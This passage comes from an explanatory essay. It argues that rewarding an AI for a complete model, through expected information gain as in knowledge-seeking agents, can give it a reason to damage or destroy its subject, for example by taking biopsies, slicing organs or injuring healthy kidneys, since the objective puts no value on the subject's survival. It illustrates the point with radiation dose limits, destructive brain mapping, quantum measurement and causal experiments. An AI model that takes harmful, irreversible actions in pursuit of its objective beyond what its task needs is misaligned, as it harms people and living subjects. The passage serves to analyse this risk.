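# Why rewarding an AI for a complete model can push it to destroy what it studies

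## What is the difference between a complete model and a sufficient one?

A model is a description, equation or simulation that stands in for a real thing, such as an organ, a forest or a market. A model is more complete the more closely it matches the real thing, and sufficient if it does a particular job. The distinction matters in artificial intelligence because whoever trains a system to study something must decide which of these to reward. One argument holds that rewarding closeness for its own sake gives a capable system a reason to take apart whatever it studies.

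A doctor examining a patient's kidney needs to know whether it filters blood well enough. A blood test for creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, is often enough to decide what to do next, and it leaves the kidney intact. Now suppose someone pays a researcher for every fact about that same kidney. The creatinine reading earns a little, but the researcher can earn more by counting the filtering units (very roughly a million), tracing every capillary and identifying the contents of every cell. Blood tests can't reveal most of these facts. Eventually the researcher has to take a biopsy to keep earning, and then slice up the organ, even without wishing the patient any harm.

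The *subject* is the thing being studied, whether an object, an organism, a society or a batch of goods. A model's *fidelity* is how much of the subject it covers and how precisely. The researcher is working towards a *complete model*, which would include every property of the subject as precisely as possible. The doctor wants a *task-sufficient model*, which is accurate enough that more accuracy would not improve the decisions made with it.

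### Completeness as an ideal

The philosopher of science Michael Weisberg, in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), treats completeness as one of several "representational ideals", goals that define what a perfect model would look like. Its rules of inclusion require a model to contain every property of the subject, the outside causes of those properties, and a structure that mirrors the causal relations inside the subject. Its rule of fidelity requires the model to represent all of this with arbitrarily high precision and accuracy, so there is no level of precision at which the theorist has finished.

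Nobody expects to achieve a complete model, but the ideal gives scientists a direction to work in, and it fits one familiar scientific habit fairly well. Galileo studied falling bodies as if the air offered no resistance, because he had no way to remove the air. *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (Rohwer and Rice, 2013) summarises Weisberg's account, in which simplifications of this kind are temporary. On that account, theorists add them to make a problem tractable and should remove them as mathematics and computing improve, with the end goal of a completely accurate representation of all the subject's properties.

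Weisberg later offered a way to put a number on fidelity. In Weisberg's *Validating Idealized Models* the similarity of a model to its subject depends on the features they share, with a penalty for the features they do not. Leaving aside a further division between what a subject is like and the mechanisms that make it so, the score has roughly this form:

$$S = \frac{f(M \cap T)}{f(M \cap T) + f(M - T) + f(T - M)}$$

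Here $M$ is the set of the model's features, $T$ is the set of the subject's features, and $f$ gives each feature a weight. The score is 1 when the model and subject share every feature on the list and 0 when they share none.

A model's score depends mostly on how the features are weighted. Suppose the list for the kidney has ten features, and a model gets four right and leaves out the other six. With equal weights it scores 0.4. If only two features bear on the treatment, and the model gets both right, then putting all the weight on those two raises its score to 1. Weisberg holds that the scientific purpose sets the weights. A completeness standard lists every feature and gives each one some weight, whatever the purpose.

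In one of Weisberg's own examples, scientists studying what makes central European beech forests patchy instead added detail where it might bear on that question. An early model represented the forest as a flat grid. Its successor, BEFORE, divided each square into four layers of height so that its builders could represent storms toppling the tallest trees. This produced a new result, that the traces of an extreme storm take about a century to disappear. The builders deliberately left out the physiology of individual trees.

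### Sufficiency, and what it depends on

Wendy Parker carefully defines the rival standard in *Model Evaluation* (2020). A model is adequate for a purpose, in a given type of use, if and only if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. Her example is a computer model of storm surge, the rise in sea level near a hurricane. Forecasters want to know whether the water at certain points on the coast will pass preset danger levels within 48 hours. If they can nearly always use the model to predict this correctly, it is adequate, whatever it leaves out about the sea.

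A sufficient model has to be close enough to its subject and also suit its users, their method, the circumstances and the goal, all at once. More fidelity can therefore make a model worse. Parker describes equations so accurate and so complicated that the people using them cannot find the explanation they contain. Speed can also matter, as it did for a model of the Rhine delta that planners needed for trying out many water policies within a five-year programme. A slower, more faithful model might have been useless to them.

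Rohwer and Rice give a sharper example, the Hawk-Dove game, a simple model of animals competing for food or mates. It assumes an infinite population, random pairing and asexual reproduction. Biologists used it to show that natural selection acting on individuals could produce restraint in fighting across a wide range of species. Adding realistic detail would not improve this explanation, because it would tie the model to one population and lose that generality.

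Philosophers still disagree about how complete a model should be. Cassini's *Deidealization* contrasts most realists, who think a model with fewer idealizations describes its subject more truthfully, with pragmatists, who weigh the drawbacks of each added detail. Luo and Chua's *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (2026) argues from cases in physics that the standard philosophical account of removing idealizations is itself too idealized. So the pursuit of completeness describes, at best, part of how science works. The argument about AI doesn't depend entirely on how scientists work, because a designer can specify a goal that no human scientist has ever followed.

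Adequacy in Parker's sense is a weaker condition than task-sufficiency. Many purposes can be achieved to different degrees, which Parker ranks from the minimum acceptable to the most desired. A model that reaches the minimum is adequate, though a more accurate one might serve the purpose better. A model is task-sufficient only when greater accuracy would no longer help with the task.

The other complication, which Parker grants, is that accurate representation can itself be someone's purpose. For the researcher who is paid for every fact, only a complete model would fully achieve the purpose, so a sufficient model would have to be complete. The doctor and the researcher therefore differ in their purposes, since more detail eventually stops being useful for the doctor's but always remains useful for the researcher's.

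Choosing the researcher's purpose is also understandable. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case from microbiome research to argue that adequacy can be a poor test when one group generates data and another uses it. The designer of a general scientific AI is in much the same position. If nobody knows what questions later users will bring, "learn everything" looks like the cautious instruction.

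### Writing completeness down for a machine

A learning system needs a numerical goal. Weisberg's score cannot directly provide one, because computing it requires already knowing the subject's features, which the system is meant to discover. Designers can avoid this problem by scoring the change in the learner's own beliefs instead.

The learner starts with a set of hypotheses about the subject and a probability for each. Its uncertainty is the *entropy* of those probabilities, measured in bits:

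$$H = -\sum_h p(h)\,\log_2 p(h)$$

Before making an observation, the learner can work out what it would believe after each possible result, and how likely each result is. The *expected information gain* of the observation is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards:

$$\text{EIG} = H(\text{prior}) - \sum_o P(o)\,H(\text{posterior after } o)$$

Suppose a kidney is failing from one of four equally likely causes, A, B, C or D, so the entropy is 2 bits. One test separates A and B from C and D. Either result leaves two equally likely causes, or 1 bit of entropy, so the expected gain is 1 bit. A second test shows only whether the cause is A. A quarter of the time it identifies the cause, and the rest of the time it leaves three equally likely causes, or about 1.58 bits. The average remaining entropy is about 1.19 bits, so the expected gain is only about 0.81 bits. A learner that scores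 tests by expected gain therefore runs the first one.

Now suppose that A and B call for the same drug, and that the first test has narrowed the field to those two. A further test to tell A from B has an expected gain of 1 bit, as much as the first. It is worth nothing to the doctor, because the prescription stays the same either way. Expected information gain doesn't reflect this, but decision theorists have a separate measure that does, called the value of information.

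The same is true of precision. If a learner regards every value in some range as equally likely, each further decimal place of a measurement adds about 3.32 bits (the base-2 logarithm of ten). The tenth decimal place therefore scores as much as the first, though very few decisions depend on it. An observation also cannot score below zero on average, so this measure rates a test, at worst, as teaching nothing.

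A reward for information gain does not always reward completeness. If the only hypotheses are the four causes, the learner gains 2 bits and can gain no more. The reward approaches Weisberg's ideal when the hypotheses are fine enough to distinguish every property of the subject at every level of precision. It then becomes a *completeness objective*, meaning a goal or reward that rises with every gain in fidelity, whether or not the gain is useful.

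*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent that pursues only knowledge. The paper starts from an objection to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that plans to collect as much reward as possible in an unknown environment. AIXI depends on some "teacher" to define the rewards. Orseau's agent needs no teacher, and its goal is "to entirely explore its world in an optimal way", so it studies its whole environment.

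The 2011 agent sought observations it could not predict, so it was drawn to pure noise. In 2013, Orseau and colleagues proposed a version that scores the change in the agent's beliefs instead. The expected size of that change is the expected information gain defined above. From here on, *knowledge-seeking agent* means this version, which chooses its actions only to maximise expected information gain.

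In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) put a small working version of the agent in a maze on a ten-by-ten grid, where one tile dispensed a reward at random. By step 200 the agent had long since visited every tile it could reach, but it was still motivated to explore because it was not yet quite sure where the dispenser was.

### The argument in steps

With these pieces in place, the argument that a completeness objective endangers its subject runs as follows.

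1. Past some point, further gains in fidelity usually need *invasive measurement*, which alters or damages the subject, or *consuming measurement*, after which the subject, or the part under examination, no longer exists as it was.
2. A completeness objective rewards those gains, however small or useless they are.
3. The objective contains no term for the subject's survival, so damage in itself costs the agent nothing.
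4. The agent is able to make the damaging measurements. It has the instruments and the access, and nobody stops it.
5. The agent therefore has a reason to dismantle the subject.

Premises 2 and 3 concern the objective, so anyone can check them by reading how the designer defined the reward. Premises 1 and 4 are empirical. Premise 1 is a general claim about matter, living things and instruments, and because it is qualified by "usually", the conclusion must be too. Premise 4 depends on the system. It is false of a program that can only read a database of old kidney scans, but might be true of one that can order laboratory work.

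"Reason" here means only that, once the harmless observations have run out, an action that breaks the subject scores higher than one that leaves it alone. A real system might not act on that, partly because training does not always produce an agent that pursues its reward. A ruined subject also yields no more observations, so a learner that plans far ahead might hold back. Ruining the subject is a little like the traps for exploring agents that Leike (2016) warns about in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*.

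Rewarding the AI for a model that is sufficient for its task changes only premise 2. The AI is no longer rewarded for gains in fidelity that don't improve the decision. This protects the kidney because the doctor's question happens to be one that can be answered without harming it. It would not protect a match if the task were to find out whether that particular match will light.

No single paper sets out the whole argument. The ideal of completeness and its rival come from the philosophy of modelling, and the agent comes from the mathematical theory of learning. The argument depends heavily on Premise 1, which belongs to physics and biology. If a camera could record every detail of a kidney from outside the body, the researcher would never need to operate.

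## Why do the last details often require damaging the thing studied?

According to Premise 1, improving a model's fidelity past some point usually requires a measurement that damages the subject or uses it up. This is clearly false for some subjects, such as stars, because astronomers can keep refining their estimate of a star's brightness for centuries without affecting it. The premise is most plausible for small structures inside soft, opaque things, and most of what there is to learn about a kidney involves such structures. For X-ray images of cells and wiring maps of brains, physicists and biologists have worked out fairly closely how much damage is needed to capture the finest details.

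### The dose needed for a sharper image

An ordinary light microscope does little harm to a cell, but it can't show detail much finer than the wavelength of light. Du and Jacobsen (2020), in *Relative merits and limiting factors for x-ray and electron microscopy*, put the practical limit for unlabelled soft material at about 100 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). A cell's outer membrane is less than 10 nm thick. Fluorescent labels let light microscopes locate molecules more finely than this, but only the molecules that carry a label. To see everything in the cell in detail that fine, a microscopist needs radiation with a shorter wavelength, such as X-rays or a beam of electrons.

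Both kinds of radiation break molecules. On average, organic material loses one chemical bond for every 35 electronvolts (a very small unit of energy) that it absorbs. An X-ray helps to form the picture only if it scatters off the specimen without losing energy. In carbon, at the X-ray energy in Du and Jacobsen's example, absorption is about 13 times as common as useful scattering, and an absorbed X-ray deposits all its energy in the specimen. The specimen therefore absorbs about 130,000 electronvolts for every useful X-ray, which breaks about 3,700 bonds at the average rate.

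Sharper images need more X-rays. *An assessment of the resolution limitation due to radiation-damage* (Howells, Beetz and colleagues, 2005) calculates how many more for X-ray diffraction microscopy, where a computer reconstructs the image from the pattern of scattered X-rays. It treats the specimen as a stack of tiny cubes, or voxels, whose width, $d$, is the size of the finest detail in the image.

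1. The face of a voxel has area $d^2$. If $N$ X-rays fall on each unit of area, then $Nd^2$ of them hit the voxel.
2. Passing through the voxel slightly disturbs the X-ray wave, by an amount proportional to the thickness $d$. The energy in a wave depends on the square of its height, so the fraction of X-rays that scatter is proportional to $d^2$.
3. Multiplying these together, the number of X-rays that the voxel scatters is proportional to $Nd^4$.
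4. The detector must catch some fixed number $P$ of X-rays to distinguish the voxel from random noise, however small the voxel is. By a common standard, the Rose criterion, the signal should be five times the noise. A count of $P$ randomly arriving X-rays fluctuates by about $\sqrt{P}$, so $P/\sqrt{P} = 5$ and $P = 25$.
5. To keep $P$ at 25 as the voxel shrinks, $N$ has to rise in proportion to $1/d^4$. The *dose*, which is the energy absorbed per kilogram, rises with it.

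In symbols, with $\sigma$ for the voxel's effective size as a target and $D$ for the dose:

$$\sigma = r_e^2\,\lambda^2\,|\rho|^2\,d^4 \qquad\qquad D = \frac{\mu\,h\nu}{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{P}{\sigma}\;\propto\;\frac{1}{d^4}$$

Here $r_e$ is the classical radius of the electron (a constant), $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $\rho$ is the electron density in the voxel, $\mu$ is the fraction of X-rays absorbed per unit of depth, $h\nu$ is the energy of one X-ray photon, and $\varepsilon$ is the density of the material. Only $d$ changes as the image gets sharper.

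Going from 100 nm to 10 nm therefore takes 10,000 times the dose, and going on to 1 nm would multiply the dose by 10,000 again. The same is true in three dimensions, because by a theorem of Hegerl and Hoppe, a three-dimensional reconstruction needs the same total dose as a flat image of equal resolution and statistical quality. A reconstruction that is ten times sharper also has a thousand times as many voxels, so a learner rewarded for information can gain a lot from it.

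Howells and colleagues tested the fourth-power law on freeze-dried yeast by giving it longer and longer exposures and recording the finest detail that rose above the detector's noise each time. Most of their data fitted the law, but some did not, and the lowest exponent they measured was 3.1. Even with that exponent, a tenfold sharper image would take about 1,300 times the dose, instead of 10,000.

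### How much radiation a specimen can take

The other half of the calculation is the dose at which the radiation destroys the detail it is meant to reveal. No simple theory gives this number, so Howells and colleagues collected values from earlier X-ray and electron experiments and ran their own experiment to fill a gap in the X-ray data. For about 24 hours, they alternated strong exposures of a crystal of ribosomes, the structures that build a cell's proteins, with weak exposures that showed how much of the diffraction pattern was left. The spots that carried the finest detail faded first.

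Together, the results suggested that the dose a frozen specimen can tolerate, in grays (joules per kilogram), is roughly $10^8$ times the resolution in nanometres. Finer detail requires a higher dose, but the specimen can tolerate less. The two doses are equal near 10 nm, at about a billion grays. At 5 nm, the image would need 16 times as much radiation and the specimen could tolerate only half as much, so the required dose would be 32 times the tolerable one.

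Howells and colleagues predicted the 10 nm limit, assuming that specimens would hold up about as well under their method as under the others. Crystallographers already see much finer detail because a crystal spreads the dose over at least a hundred million copies of the same molecule, which is impossible with a subject that exists only once.

Du and Jacobsen suspect that limits based on fading spots are too pessimistic. The spots depend on the exact spacing of atoms, which doesn't matter to an image with a resolution of a few nanometres. They point to firmer limits, such as the dose at which bubbles form in the surrounding ice, around 160 billion grays. If that were the only limit, the specimen could take 160 times the dose at which Howells and colleagues' two lines cross. But the required dose grows as the fourth power of sharpness, so the image would be only about 3.6 times sharper, with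 a resolution just under 3 nm.

All of these limits concern the image, and the specimen is a frozen cell that nobody expects to recover. Du and Jacobsen also list doses that harm living things. The table below pairs some of them with the finest detail an X-ray image could show at the same dose. The last column is calculated from the fourth-power law, using a billion grays at 10 nm as the reference point. Its figures are rough, but a threefold error in the dose would change them by only about a third.

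| Dose (grays) | Effect | Finest detail at that dose |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | Kills half the people exposed to it | 1,200 nm |
| 130 | Incapacitates miniature pigs at once | 530 nm |
| 1,000 to 2,500 | Kills 90% of *Deinococcus radiodurans*, a bacterium known for resisting radiation | 250 to 320 nm |
| 20,000 | Stops muscle fibrils contracting | 150 nm |
| 120,000 | Changes the structure of living hamster cells immediately and drastically | 100 nm |
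| 20 million | Blurs the atomic order of frozen crystals | 27 nm |

An X-ray image at 100 nm, about the finest detail that unlabelled light microscopy can resolve, requires a dose of roughly 100,000 grays. That is at least 40 times the dose that kills nine in ten of these unusually tough bacteria. On these figures, X-rays show more detail than light only at doses that no known cell is likely to survive. Someone with a specific question can often avoid such doses, for example by labelling one protein and watching it glow, but a learner trying to capture the whole cell at 10 nm can't.

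### Why a wiring map starts with a dead brain

Electrons do less damage than X-rays for each useful scattering, depositing only about 66 electronvolts, but they can't get through much material without scattering several times and fogging the image. Du and Jacobsen find that electron microscopes have a large advantage only in specimens much thinner than 0.3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), or a little over 1 micrometre with the best equipment. A whole brain is far too thick. Other electron microscopes scan the surface of a block instead, so researchers have to remove that surface to image what lies beneath.

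A *connectome* is a map of every neuron in a brain and the synapses, or junctions, through which they signal to one another. Synapses are so small and densely packed that nearly all existing maps rely on electron microscopes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the mapping as "inherently destructive". Researchers fix the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, remove it, cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick, and image the sections. Software then traces each neuron from one image to the next, and people correct the mistakes.

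In September 2026 an international team published the complete connectome of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, which includes the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, 2026) reports 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and the equivalent of 44 years of human labour on the reconstruction. The earlier preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), gives slightly different figures but describes in detail what happened to the flies.

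The team dissected hundreds of five-day-old males because they needed one nervous system with the neck intact, and the neck is fragile. They fixed and stained the tissue, examined 44 specimens with X-ray scans, and kept the best. They then cut it with a heated knife into 66 slabs, each 20 micrometres thick. Seven electron microscopes imaged the slabs over 13 months. After each image, a beam of ions milled away about 8 nm of tissue to expose the next layer, so a single slab took roughly 2,500 passes. The process destroyed the nervous system and produced 160 trillion voxels of data.

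This is a consuming measurement in the strict sense, yet the result falls well short of a complete model. The software detected 312 million receiving sites, the points where a neuron picks up another's signal. Berg and colleagues report that only 40.1% of the connections join two neurons that people had checked, a figure they regard as good by the standards of the field. Electron microscopes also give little direct information about chemistry, such as which receptors sit at a synapse or which ion channels (pores that carry electrical signals) a neuron has, and both affect how the neuron behaves. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue in a gel, can keep labels on selected proteins, but nobody can now use it on this fly because the ion beam has milled the tissue away.

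For most purposes that doesn't matter, because another fly will do. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5% of the neurons to cell types that other teams had found in other flies, so most of what they learned is true of fruit flies in general, but some of it is true only of this one. For example, an earlier study of the same fly's right optic lobe, which processes signals from the eye, found that one type of neuron was missing. When the team finished the left lobe, they found that type there and concluded that the right lobe had probably developed wrongly. An AI rewarded for a complete model of one particular fly is also rewarded for learning facts like this, which it can't learn from any other fly.

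### Recording the brain before slicing it

Fixed tissue shows how neurons connect but not what they were doing. The MICrONS project, an American research consortium, therefore recorded part of a mouse's brain while the mouse was alive and mapped the wiring afterwards. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the mouse stood on a treadmill with its head held still for 14 sessions of 80 minutes over six days. A microscope tracked the activity of about 75,000 neurons in its visual cortex, taking six to ten readings a second. The researchers then fixed, sliced and imaged a cubic millimetre of that region. This sample is about 0.2% of the brain and contains approximately 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses.

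Researchers have to record the brain's activity before slicing it, because nobody can record activity from slices. The project also raises the question of how much they could learn by recording the living brain without slicing it.

So far, neuroscientists have to choose between avoiding harm and recording in detail. A magnetic resonance scanner can image a whole human brain without breaking the skin, but even in a high-resolution scan, each cubic millimetre combines the signals of tens of thousands of neurons. Microscopes can follow up to a million separate neurons in a mouse's cortex, but at only about two readings a second, and the mouse has around 70 million neurons. Experimenters usually have to put a window in the skull and alter the neurons' genes so that they glow when active, though the mouse can survive this for weeks. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded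 more than 90% of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish and about half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 300.

Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013), in *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, estimated what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse brain. A nerve impulse lasts about two thousandths of a second, so they assumed a thousand readings a second from each of 75 million neurons. At one bit per reading, that is 75 billion bits a second. They identified several obstacles to collecting all of this without harming the brain.

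The first limit is heat. Brain tissue can warm by about 2 °C for some hours without severe damage, and about 40 milliwatts of extra power warms a mouse's brain that much. At 75 billion bits a second, this allows about half a trillionth of a joule per bit for everything the instruments do inside the brain.

The brain also has little room for instruments. Marblestone and colleagues assumed that instruments could displace up to 1% of its volume without damaging it. Divided among all the neurons, that space gives each one a cube less than 4 micrometres across for its sensor and wiring.

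Instruments that stay outside the brain avoid both problems, but they have to image through tissue that scatters visible light within a fraction of a millimetre. Zanichelli and colleagues put the maximum depth for resolving single cells at about 1 to 1.5 millimetres, which leaves much of a mouse's brain too deep to image at that resolution.

Marblestone and colleagues call these figures first approximations. The 1% threshold is a guess, and their heat model probably understates how well a brain can cool itself. The brain also takes two or three minutes to reach its final temperature, so a short recording could use more power. But modest corrections would not close the gap between these limits and existing instruments. Twelve years later, Zanichelli and colleagues similarly saw no current or easily foreseeable technology that could record all of a mouse's neurons at once at a useful speed,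 with the speculative exception of "neural dust", tiny implants that use ultrasound to draw power and send data.

They are more hopeful about wiring maps of mammals, which they consider very hard but not limited in the same way. Fixed tissue doesn't move, overheat or need a blood supply. The fly had lived for five days, but its nervous system spent more than a year under the microscopes. Killing the subject makes the structural details easier to get because it removes the limits on heat, time and access that come with keeping an animal alive. But no one can record the brain's activity afterwards. An agent rewarded for capturing both structure and activity would do well to copy MICrONS, which recorded the living brain first and sliced it later.

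### One cell and one clam

The researcher paid for every fact about a kidney would also want to know which genes each of its cells is using. The usual method is single-cell RNA sequencing. A cell makes working copies of its active genes in RNA, and to read them a laboratory normally bursts the cell and collects what comes out. The result can cover thousands of genes, but only at one moment. The researcher can only infer what the cell would have done the next day by looking at other cells that seem similar.

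A clam known as Ming is a popular example of the same problem. Ming was an ocean quahog, a species that adds a line to its shell each year. Researchers collected it off Iceland in 2006, cut through the shell and counted a little over 400 lines. A more careful count, published in 2013, did the clam no further harm and gave 507, which made Ming the oldest individual animal whose age anyone had measured in this way. Ming probably died when the crew froze the catch on board, before anyone knew it was unusual, but newspapers reported, a little unfairly, that scientists had killed it to find out how old it was. Nobody could have spared Ming because of its age, since they discovered its age only after it was dead.

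## Is the link between detail and damage a law or a limit of today's instruments?

The fruit fly had to die because electron microscopes can't image the inside of an intact brain, and a better instrument might spare the next one. But no instrument will ever help with some subjects, because under quantum theory nobody can learn about an unknown state without changing it, and some questions about cause and effect can't be answered without interfering with the subject. Premise 1 will always be true where a law of this sort applies, but better tools could make it false elsewhere.

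### Measuring an unknown quantum state

A *quantum state* describes something like an atom or a photon (a particle of light). It gives the probability of every result of every possible measurement. Busch (2007), in *No Information Without Disturbance*, proves that a measurement gives no information about the state if it leaves every possible state unchanged.

A photon's polarisation, the direction in which its wave vibrates, is a simple example. Suppose a photon vibrates at 45 degrees and enters a crystal that sends vertically polarised photons one way and horizontally polarised photons another. It is equally likely to take either path, and afterwards it vibrates vertically or horizontally. The experimenter has a result, but no later test of that photon can recover the original 45-degree angle.

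Busch's proof is short. It concerns pure states, which are those that aren't statistical mixtures of other states.

1. Suppose a measurement has two results, yes and no, and that on average over both it leaves every pure state $\varphi$ as it was.
2. A pure state can't be a mixture of different states, so the photon must be in state $\varphi$ after a yes and also after a no.
3. The only thing left for the measurement to determine is $\lambda$, the probability of a yes.
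4. The equations that describe measurements are linear, and this forces $\lambda$ to be the same number for every $\varphi$.
5. A yes is therefore equally likely whatever the state was, so seeing one teaches the experimenter nothing.

The theorem applies to measurements that must work for any state. If the experimenter already knows that the photon is either vertical or horizontal, the crystal shows which without changing the photon's state. "Disturbance" here means any change of state, however slight, and physicists can reduce it by learning less. *Information Tradeoff Relations for Finite-Strength Quantum Measurements* gives the example of an eavesdropper on a quantum-encrypted message, who must disturb the message more to learn more.

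### How many copies a complete description takes

Measuring a photon destroys the evidence of its original state, so physicists learn an unknown state by preparing many identical copies and measuring those. *Full tomography* means recovering the entire state this way. The number of copies needed depends on the state's dimension, $D$, which doubles with each added qubit (the quantum version of a bit), so $n$ qubits have $D = 2^n$. Describing a general state of dimension $D$ takes $D^2 - 1$ separate numbers.

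O'Donnell and Wright showed in *Efficient quantum tomography* (2015) that on the order of $D^2/\varepsilon^2$ copies are enough for full tomography, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed in the predicted probability of any measurement result. Jeongwan Haah and colleagues proved in *Sample-optimal tomography of quantum states* (2015) that no method can do better in general, apart from a constant factor. For 50 qubits, $D^2$ is about $10^{30}$. At a billion copies a second, that would take 40 trillion years, even before dividing by $\varepsilon^2$.

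Prior knowledge reduces the number of copies needed. Scharnhorst, Spilecki and Wright (2025), in *Optimal lower bounds for quantum state tomography*, established that learning a state known to be a mixture of at most $r$ pure states takes on the order of $rD/\varepsilon^2$ copies. A pure state of 50 qubits therefore needs about $10^{15}$ copies, again before dividing by $\varepsilon^2$.

Few experimenters want the whole state. Scott Aaronson asked how many copies of a state are needed to predict only a chosen list of $m$ properties, each to within $\varepsilon$, and called this task *shadow tomography*. The obvious method measures each property on fresh copies, so the number of copies grows in proportion to $m$. *Shadow Tomography of Quantum States* (2017) showed that far fewer are enough, because carefully designed measurements can reuse copies. The number grew only with powers of $\log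 m$, $\log D$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

Other methods avoided any dependence on $D$, but the best general one needed a number of copies that grew with $\sqrt{m}$. Whether one method could avoid $D$ and still grow only with powers of $\log m$ remained open until August 2026, when two teams independently showed that it could. Jeronimo, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Dimension-Free Polylogarithmic Quantum Shadow Tomography*, and Grewal, Pelecanos and colleagues (2026), in *Pretty good shadow tomography*, arrived at the same bound. With $\delta$ for the permitted chance of failure, the number of copies is at most of the order of

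$$\frac{\log(m)\,\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

AI models generated the proof that Grewal and colleagues published. The table applies the bounds to a general state of 50 qubits, with an error of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the figures are useful only for comparison.

| Method | Copies for 1,000 properties | Copies for 1,000,000 properties |
|---|---|---|
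| Full tomography | $10^{32}$ | $10^{32}$ |
| Fresh copies for each property | 1.2 million | 1.8 billion |
| Shadow tomography (2026 bound) | 8,000 | 25,000 |
| Best proved minimum | 1,200 | 1,800 |

This is the clearest proved gap between complete and sufficient knowledge. It closes only if the list becomes extremely long. Aaronson's lower bound rises with $\log m$ until it reaches the order of $D^2/\varepsilon^2$, when the list would have roughly $e^{D^2}$ entries.

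The 2026 result requires the experimenter to know the list in advance and usually to measure many copies jointly. Both teams prove that a suitable measurement exists but don't give a practical way to carry it out. Grewal and colleagues also note that measuring each property separately is close to the best general method for an experimenter who can handle only one copy at a time.

*Classical shadows* are more practical. Hsin-Yuan Huang, Richard Kueng and John Preskill describe the method in *Predicting Many Properties of a Quantum System from Very Few Measurements* (2020). The experimenter makes a randomly chosen measurement on each copy, stores the results, and only later chooses which properties to predict from them. An earlier version, *Predicting Features of Quantum Systems from Very Few Measurements* (Huang and Kueng, 2019), guarantees accurate predictions of $m$ properties from on the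 order of $\log m$ measurements, whatever the size of the system. The guarantee covers only properties whose "Hilbert-Schmidt norm", a measure of their mathematical size, stays below a fixed bound. That includes how closely a state matches a given pure state, but excludes many properties that involve all the qubits at once.

With classical shadows, an experimenter who doesn't yet know the questions needs only a tiny fraction of the complete description. So a designer who doesn't know what later users will ask doesn't have to order an AI to learn everything, and only has to commit to a broad class of questions.

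Busch's theorem doesn't explain why a biopsy hurts a kidney. Different values of a kidney's length, or of the amount of creatinine it clears, are for practical purposes as easy to tell apart as vertically and horizontally polarized photons, so quantum theory allows someone to measure them with negligible disturbance. X-rays damage cells because the cells absorb their energy, which is an effect the theorem doesn't describe.

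Quantum theory prevents a researcher from building a literally complete model of a kidney. Such a model would include the joint quantum state of roughly $10^{25}$ atoms. Reconstructing that state by tomography would require copies of it, and there is only one of this kidney, so the researcher couldn't obtain the full state even by destroying the organ. A reward for information would still give the researcher credit for any partial information gained that way.

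### Telling a cause from an effect

Even with perfect instruments, an observer who never touches the subject cannot learn some facts about it. High blood pressure can damage the kidneys, and damaged kidneys can raise blood pressure. Suppose for simplicity that only one of these ever happens, and that a survey of a large population finds the following.

| | Damaged kidneys | Healthy kidneys |
|---|---|---|
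| High blood pressure | 40% | 10% |
| Normal blood pressure | 10% | 40% |

If blood pressure is the cause, then half the population has high pressure, and 80% of that half develop kidney damage, compared with 20% of everyone else. If the kidneys are the cause, half the population has damaged kidneys, and 80% of that half develop high pressure, compared with 20% of the rest. Both accounts give exactly this table, since half of 80% is 40% either way. In symbols, with $x$ for blood pressure and $y$ for the state of the kidneys:

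$$P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(x, y) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

Surveying more people makes the percentages more precise but doesn't help decide between the two accounts. If the two are equally likely at the start, the learner has 1 bit of uncertainty about which is true, and surveying another million people is expected to remove none of it.

An experiment can test whether high blood pressure causes kidney damage or kidney damage causes high blood pressure. Doctors could give a new group a drug that keeps blood pressure normal from youth. If pressure is the cause, 20% of the group will still develop kidney damage, and if the kidneys are the cause, 50% will. Causal theorists write these as probabilities of $y$ given $\mathrm{do}(x)$, where "do" means that someone set the value of $x$ rather than only observing it. The first patient is expected to provide about 0.07 bits of information, and after enough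 patients the learner has almost the full bit needed to tell the two hypotheses apart. The experiment destroys nothing and may well help the patients.

The experiment isn't always so benign. Suppose the learner has ruled out pressure as the cause but suspects that an inherited disorder independently produces both conditions. Testing the drug wouldn't distinguish this from the case in which the kidneys are the cause, because half the group would develop kidney damage either way. Someone would have to change the kidneys and watch the blood pressure, either by giving healthy kidneys to people with damaged ones or by damaging healthy kidneys. With the numbers in the table, these two experiments have the same expected information gain, so a learner scored only on that would be indifferent between them.

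Passive observation can sometimes show what causes what. Knowing which condition came first can rule out one direction, and so can a third variable or a justified assumption about the form of the random variation. Natural variation can also serve as an experiment. A gene that happens to lower blood pressure does roughly what a blood pressure drug would, and researchers need only look at who carries it. Astronomers have learned a great deal about cause and effect in stars without interfering with one. The mathematical result is that passive data *can* fit several causal structures equally well, and when it does, they can't be told apart until something intervenes.

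### Reading a scroll without opening it

In many cases, no law makes the damage unavoidable. When Vesuvius erupted in AD 79, it turned a library of papyrus scrolls in the Roman town of Herculaneum into lumps of carbon. After the scrolls were discovered in the eighteenth century, scholars tried to open them with weights, chemicals, gases and even pulverisation. Kolirin (2026) reports in *Papyrus scroll burnt to a crisp during Vesuvius eruption deciphered with help* that these attempts often damaged or destroyed the scrolls. For more than two centuries, anyone studying the collection could reasonably have concluded that a scroll could not be read without ruining it.

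One of the damaged scrolls, PHerc. 1667, was largely intact when excavated. People tried to open it in the nineteenth century, in 1969 and again in the 1980s. According to Vesuvius Challenge's *An entire Herculaneum scroll has been read for the first time* (2026), these attempts destroyed the outer layers and left a core about 8 cm tall of a scroll originally 19 to 24 cm tall. Scholars gave what remained a readability score of zero.

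In June 2026, the same core became the first Herculaneum scroll that anyone had read in full without opening it. *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus* (Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

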